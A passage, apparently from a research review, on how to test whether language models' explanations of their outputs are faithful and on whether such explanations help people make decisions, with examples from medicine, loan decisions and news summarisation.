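The inputs should be natural, so that an edit changes the factor under test and little else. Mayne and colleagues criticise random word insertions for producing text unlike what models normally receive. Moving a sentence or changing a finding is usually safer. A resampling baseline is also necessary, though it matters less in the validation studies on short answers, where researchers can read the probability of each option directly.

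The tester should also score a control explanation of the same output that is as fluent and specific as the original but gives a different reason. In the unlearning experiments, for example, the raw scores looked meaningful until the researchers tried irrelevant knowledge. An explanation from another model that gave the same answer is a convenient control, but it may also be true of the model being tested. If the tester has planted the rule that the model follows, they can choose a control they know is false.

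Fifth, the test should already have distinguished true explanations from false ones in cases where the cause was known, using outputs of the same kind and length as those it will be used on. The first four conditions make a result easier to interpret, but a test could meet all of them and still measure something other than faithfulness. No test for explanations of paragraphs appears to have met the fifth condition so far.

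### Explanations that support decisions

Herrewijnen and colleagues, who reject masking tests for language models, argue that evaluators should also check whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. An explanation can be faithful but too technical to help anyone. They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to assess rather than a report on how the model works. For example, a medical system could give the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

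One proposal is to compare people's accuracy, confidence, speed and workload with and without explanations. For non-experts, a study could check whether explanations help them notice errors and decide when to ask for human review. These experiments are feasible now and work as well when the model outputs a paragraph as when it outputs a label. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary.

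Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people can't safely act on a false explanation, and they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. But they also suggest that an explanation's value doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. The two positions are compatible only if the user can check the explanation's argument independently. A doctor who reads that a patient's low calcium supports a diagnosis can look at the blood results, so it matters little whether the calcium influenced the model. A rejected loan applicant who reads that their income was too low can't check whether that was the reason. If the real cause was their postcode, they may spend a year raising their income and be rejected again.

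Even doctors may need to know which evidence a model used, for example if they learn that a symptom it cited was recorded by mistake. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, only 19% of the symptoms that medical models cited drove their answers, as measured by removing them. The best category, anatomy, reached only 32%. Removal probably understates the influence of symptoms that overlap with other evidence.

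Experiments on decisions could measure this risk by deliberately including false explanations. A news editor could read summaries from the two summarisers, each with either the true or the false account of how the model chose its content, then decide which new articles need a human to check for a missing cause. An editor who wrongly believed that copy B looks for official reports would not ask for a check on an article whose report came in the last sentence, and the summary would leave out the cause.
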